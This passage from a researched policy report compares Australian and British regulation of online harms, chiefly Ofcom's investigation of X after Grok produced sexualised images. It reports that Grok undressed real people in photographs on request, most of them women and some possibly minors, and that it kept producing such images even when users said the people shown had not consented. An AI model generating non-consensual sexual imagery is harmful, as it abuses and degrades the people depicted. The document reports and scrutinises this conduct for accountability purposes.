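Anyone who receives a removal notice can ask the Administrative Review Tribunal to review it. The tribunal is independent of eSafety and can replace eSafety's decision, whereas in South Korea an objection goes back to the commission that made the request. In July 2025 the tribunal overturned a notice ordering X to remove a post by a Canadian campaigner, Chris Elston, about a transgender man. The tribunal was not satisfied that the post met the test for adult cyber abuse, which requires an intention to cause serious harm.

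Review can be slow, and it is not always clear which decisions qualify. Celine Baumgarten challenged an informal alert that eSafety had sent to X about one of her posts, and the tribunal ruled in February 2025 that it could review the alert. eSafety appealed in March, and the Federal Court of Australia gave its judgment almost 11 months later, on 18 February 2026, according to the case file for *eSafety Commissioner v Celine Gillian Baumgarten*.

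The best-known dispute over eSafety's reach began in April 2024, when it ordered X to remove 65 posts containing video of a man stabbing a bishop in a Sydney church. X blocked the posts in Australia, but eSafety wanted them hidden worldwide, partly because Australians could get around the block with a virtual private network. The Federal Court granted a temporary order, then refused to extend it in May. Justice Kennett held that a worldwide block went beyond the "reasonable steps" the Act required, because Australian law would have governed what people in other countries could see. eSafety dropped the case the following month.

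The rules on intimate images also require "reasonable steps". If X blocked a deepfake only in Australia, the ruling would make it hard for eSafety to demand that X block it elsewhere, even though relatives or colleagues of the woman shown could still see it abroad.

Intimate images have caused less controversy than these other cases because, as in South Korea, a test based on sexual content and consent depends less on opinion. The same test limits how eSafety can help people harmed by other fakes. eSafety told a parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 that it may be unable to seek the removal of a distressing face swap or fake dance video that is not sexual. The image-based abuse scheme would not have covered the re-edited speech by President Yoon that South Korea's commission sought to block.

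The duty of care involves harder judgments, and it drew much stronger objections. In *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, a Liberal Party statement on the September draft, the opposition complained that the bill did too little to protect journalism and gave the communications minister too much power. The American ambassador said vague definitions of harm, backed by such large penalties, would push platforms to censor lawful speech. A company does have a reason to remove too much if it risks 5 percent of its revenue for leaving something up and little for taking it down.

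The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) examined whether the duty of care was clear enough and how the law defined serious harm. It also considered what to exclude, discussing public interest, public health and religious material separately, and included the responsible department's responses. The government mainly answered its critics by arguing that the law puts the burden on platforms, which can recognise and fix these dangers now that the technology has matured. Opposition leader Angus Taylor has promised to repeal the Act if his party wins the 2028 election.

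## Britain: duties on platforms and the investigation of X over Grok

Britain already enforces the kind of duty that Australia legislated in November 2026. The illegal content rules of the Online Safety Act 2023, which took effect on 17 March 2025, class both intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material as "priority" illegal content. They apply to services where people can come across what other users post, such as social networks, forums and file-sharing sites.

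A service must first assess the risk that people in Britain will encounter such images on it, and update the assessment before making any significant change. It must then take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering the images, minimise how long they stay up, and take them down swiftly once it knows about them. Reporting must be easy for "affected persons" as well as users, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of two image board services* (2026), so a woman can report a fake of herself on a site where she has no account.

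Words like "proportionate" and "swiftly" are vague. Ofcom's codes of practice supply some of the detail by setting out measures such as easy-to-find reporting tools and enough trained moderators. A company can meet its duties by adopting the measures in the codes, or it can use others.

### One victim and one image

If a woman reports a sexual deepfake of herself on X, the company's moderators decide whether the deepfake is illegal. Ofcom (2026) said it was "not a censor" when it opened its investigation of X, and left such decisions to platforms. The woman's complaint may still help show that X's systems work badly.

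She can act against copies through StopNCII, a tool run by the British charity SWGfL. It creates the fingerprint for hash matching on her own device, so participating platforms never receive the picture. Under-18s can use a separate service, Report Remove. SWGfL's chief executive, quoted by Ofcom (2026), said the charity's research suggests that more than 369,000 women in Britain experience intimate image abuse each year.

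### Fines and court orders

Ofcom starts an investigation by collecting evidence, partly through information requests that companies are legally required to answer. If it finds reasonable grounds to think that a company has broken its duties, it sends a provisional notice of contravention setting out the evidence. The company can reply in full before Ofcom makes a final decision.

That decision can require the company to change its service or remedy harm that the breach caused. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The percentage is greater only for companies with worldwide revenue above £180 million, so even a tiny nudify service could in theory face a fine of £18 million.

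For the most serious continuing breaches, Ofcom can ask a court for "business disruption measures". The court can order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it in Britain. It must be satisfied that the order is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the country.

### What Grok produced around the new year

In late December 2025, users of X were asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. AI Forensics, a research group that studies algorithms, collected 20,000 of Grok's images and 50,000 posts mentioning it from 25 December to 1 January. Bouchaud (2026) found in *Grok Unleashed* that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and that 81 percent of those people appeared to be women, which comes to roughly 8,600 images.

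The sample does not show how many of these were sexual deepfakes, because "minimal attire" describes clothing and the researchers could not tell from an image whether the person had consented. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) explains that another 2 percent figure, for people who looked 18 or younger, came from Google's AI model Gemini. Judging age from a picture is unreliable, and the category includes 18-year-olds, who are adults.

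Other counts were larger but had similar limits. The New York Times (2026) used two AI models to sort 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, and found that people had altered pictures of women who included both celebrities and apparently ordinary users. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made an average of 190 sexualised images a minute over 11 days, or about three million in total, but AFP noted that the group did not say how many were made without consent.

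### January: ten days of quick changes

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January 2026 and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting users in Britain. X answered in time, and xAI, the company that provides the standalone Grok service, also replied that Friday. Ofcom opened its formal investigation of X on 12 January.

X had already begun to restrict the tool. After 9 January only paying subscribers could generate images, according to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026). Verified users made 22 percent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The researchers objected that X was making money from the restriction while leaving the capability in place. X then promised that, in certain jurisdictions, it would stop users from creating images of people in bikinis or underwear. On 15 January Ofcom welcomed the company's statement that it had introduced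 measures.

The measures had some effect. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half around the new year to below 10 percent on 13 and 14 January. The New York Times found that Grok mostly ignored requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

All this happened before Ofcom had decided anything. The prospect of an investigation may have led X to act sooner, but the company also faced worldwide criticism and inquiries from other regulators, including eSafety, so nobody can say how much of the change Ofcom caused.

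### February: the part of Grok that Ofcom could not investigate

X's changes did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the app and website produced far more explicit images than Grok did on X.

X's duties apply when Grok's account posts a deepfake on X, because users encounter it there. Ofcom acknowledged on 3 February that it could not act on the same deepfake if a user made it alone in the Grok app. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks, the only part of the standalone service it thought it might be able to pursue.

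Other authorities were less limited in what they could investigate. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened an investigation of X and xAI the same day. It is looking at whether the companies processed personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images, so it can examine how Grok was developed as well as what appeared on X.

Individuals can also sue. Jess Asato, a Labour MP who had campaigned against AI pornography, took xAI to court in October 2026, alleging that Grok had generated sexualised images and an abusive video of her. She wants xAI to delete the images and prevent Grok from making more, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). She could not get either remedy from Ofcom. But lawsuits are expensive, and few victims have an MP's public profile.

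### From February to December: no provisional notice

In February and March, Ofcom's researchers used accounts and devices under its control to test how X and Grok behaved, which Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists as a "behavioural audit". In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform was still hosting explicit fakes.

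On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case by setting aside X's duties to children, without making a finding on them. It had found that some accounts without age verification could open pornography on X that should have been restricted, and X fixed the fault. Ofcom said the fault had little to do with the reports about Grok that had started the investigation. It is still investigating whether X did enough about illegal content, including intimate images, and whether X's reporting and complaints systems work.

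The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that the case had entered a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. Citing Reuters, it added that Grok still produced sexualised images on request, even when users said the people shown had not consented. It did not say when or how often this happened.

Despite the label "decision phase", Ofcom said in October that it was still gathering evidence on whether it had reasonable grounds for a provisional notice (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It planned another update before the end of the year. On 2 December, 324 days after the investigation began, the case remained open and Ofcom had issued no provisional notice.

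### A nudify service fined over age checks

Ofcom has finished a case against a nudify service, but on different legal grounds. It began investigating Itai Tech, the company behind Undress.cc, on 9 May 2025. The company blocked British users soon afterwards and did not answer an information request in June. Ofcom sent a provisional notice on 17 September, allowed 20 working days for a reply, and announced its decision on 20 November, 195 days after opening the case.

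Ofcom imposed fines of £50,000 for failing to keep children out with age checks and £5,000 for ignoring the information request. Ofcom (2025) took the block on British users into account when setting the larger fine. Neither fine was for making sexual deepfakes, because the Act treated Undress.cc as a publisher of pornography, which has a duty to check its visitors' ages. Age checks alone would have been enough to comply, as under Australia's codes.

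Itai Tech paid, and Ofcom closed the case in January 2026, according to Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025). The block protects women in Britain only from users who cannot get around it, and someone in another country can still upload a British woman's photograph.

### The newer rules

Parliament and Ofcom have since added measures aimed at the images and the tools themselves. They are at different stages.

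| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Offence of creating or requesting an intimate image without consent | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| Hash matching for intimate images | Recommended in Ofcom's codes since 30 September 2026; services may use an equally effective alternative |
| Removal within 48 hours of a report | Legislated; Ofcom promised to consult by the end of 2026 on adding it to its codes |
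| Ban on nudify tools | Legislated; Ofcom gave no start date when it mentioned the ban in May 2026 |

Ofcom announced the hash matching measure in May in *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026). The measure applies to certain sites and apps, which should preferably use a database such as StopNCII's. On 9 September Ofcom warned companies that they had weeks left and began a programme to check on them, concentrating on pornography and messaging services.

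By 26 October, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services. According to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), several were installing StopNCII's system and several had blocked British users. Ofcom also opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it did not name because of the nature of the sites. These investigations concern intimate images directly, unlike the Undress.cc case, and so does one that Ofcom (2026) opened in March into two image boards.

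Hash matching should help most with pictures that circulate for years. The 48-hour rule could help more when a woman's fake is new. The 48 hours will start when someone reports the image to the platform, whereas Australia's 24 hours start only after eSafety has considered the complaint and issued a notice. But if a platform wrongly rejects a British victim's report, she will still have no regulator to overrule it, unless the final rules provide for that.

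The ban on nudify tools closes the gap that the Undress.cc case exposed, because a provider cannot comply with the ban by checking its customers' ages.

### Services abroad

The Act applies to foreign companies that provide a service to people in Britain. It does not require them to restrict what people elsewhere can see, so a platform can comply by hiding a sexual deepfake only from users in Britain. Ofcom has therefore avoided the kind of dispute that eSafety had with X over worldwide removal, but victims get less protection because the deepfake can stay visible abroad.

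Some services have ignored Ofcom. The American discussion board 4chan and seven file-sharing services did not respond to its information requests, and Ofcom opened investigations of all eight in June 2025, according to SCL's *Ofcom opens nine new investigations under Online Safety Act 2023* (2025). 4chan later sued Ofcom in an American federal court, arguing that the regulator's demands violated the site's constitutional right to free speech. Ofcom also fined the provider of fapello.com, a pornography site, £630,000 over age checks without knowing who the provider was, according to Howse's *Porn sites get UK age-check compliance warning as watchdog details recent fine* (2026).

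Ofcom has collected little of the money it is owed in fines. By 6 October 2026 it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, for a total of £135,000, less than 2 percent of the amount imposed. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety says that some companies deliberately register in places where they have to disclose little about themselves (Griffiths, 2026). Even if Ofcom finds a company's owner, a foreign court may not recognise a British judgment.

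Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay, and most of them have assets in Britain that bailiffs could seize. Ofcom has so far mainly fined small foreign sites, and those cases are a poor guide to what would happen if it fined X.

Ofcom cannot get a court order just because a company has not paid a fine, and it has to show that the breach is continuing. A site can therefore block British users when Ofcom contacts it, leave its fine unpaid and reopen later. Ofcom would like Parliament to allow orders over unpaid fines and over breaches that have stopped. It also wants the law to make clear that an order can be extended to copies of a blocked site without going back to court, which would help when sites move to new web addresses, as they have in South Korea.

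### Too broad or too slow

Platforms must have particular regard to users' freedom of expression and privacy when they choose safety measures. Users can complain to a platform if they think it has wrongly taken down a post. Companies can reply to a provisional notice and appeal against a final decision to the Upper Tribunal. The tribunal considers whether Ofcom acted lawfully, which is a narrower review than eSafety's decisions receive in Australia.

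These protections do not satisfy critics who think the Act covers too much. They mainly object that it leaves private companies to decide what is criminal, under threat of a fine if they leave illegal material up. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, worried instead that rules written for social networks could apply to a volunteer-edited encyclopedia. It lost a High Court challenge in August 2025.

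The difficult judgment about an intimate image is usually whether the person shown consented, which moderators cannot tell from the picture. A rival could report an adult performer's lawful work as abuse, and a 48-hour deadline would leave the platform little time to check. As one safeguard against this, the hash matching rules treat a match only as a prompt for the company to judge whether the image is illegal.

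The opposite criticism is that Ofcom takes too long. More than 30 MPs and peers urged it to investigate X in November 2025, before the Grok images appeared, according to PoliticsHome. When the investigation opened, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that victims would "not accept any delay", Roch Valley Radio reported. X is not the only slow case. In an update of January 2026, Ofcom (2025) said it was still working towards a provisional decision on a suicide forum that it began investigating in April 2025.

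Ofcom replies that a decision reached through a fair process is more likely to survive a challenge. That is a reasonable defence of taking months over a fine, but a weaker defence of leaving a dangerous feature running in the meantime. Ofcom seems to accept this. Griffiths told the Lords that even a reformed court process would not be especially fast, and suggested letting Ofcom order temporary action itself in urgent cases, with safeguards. With that power, Ofcom might have ordered X in the first week of January to switch off Grok's image editing, before X had given its full defence.
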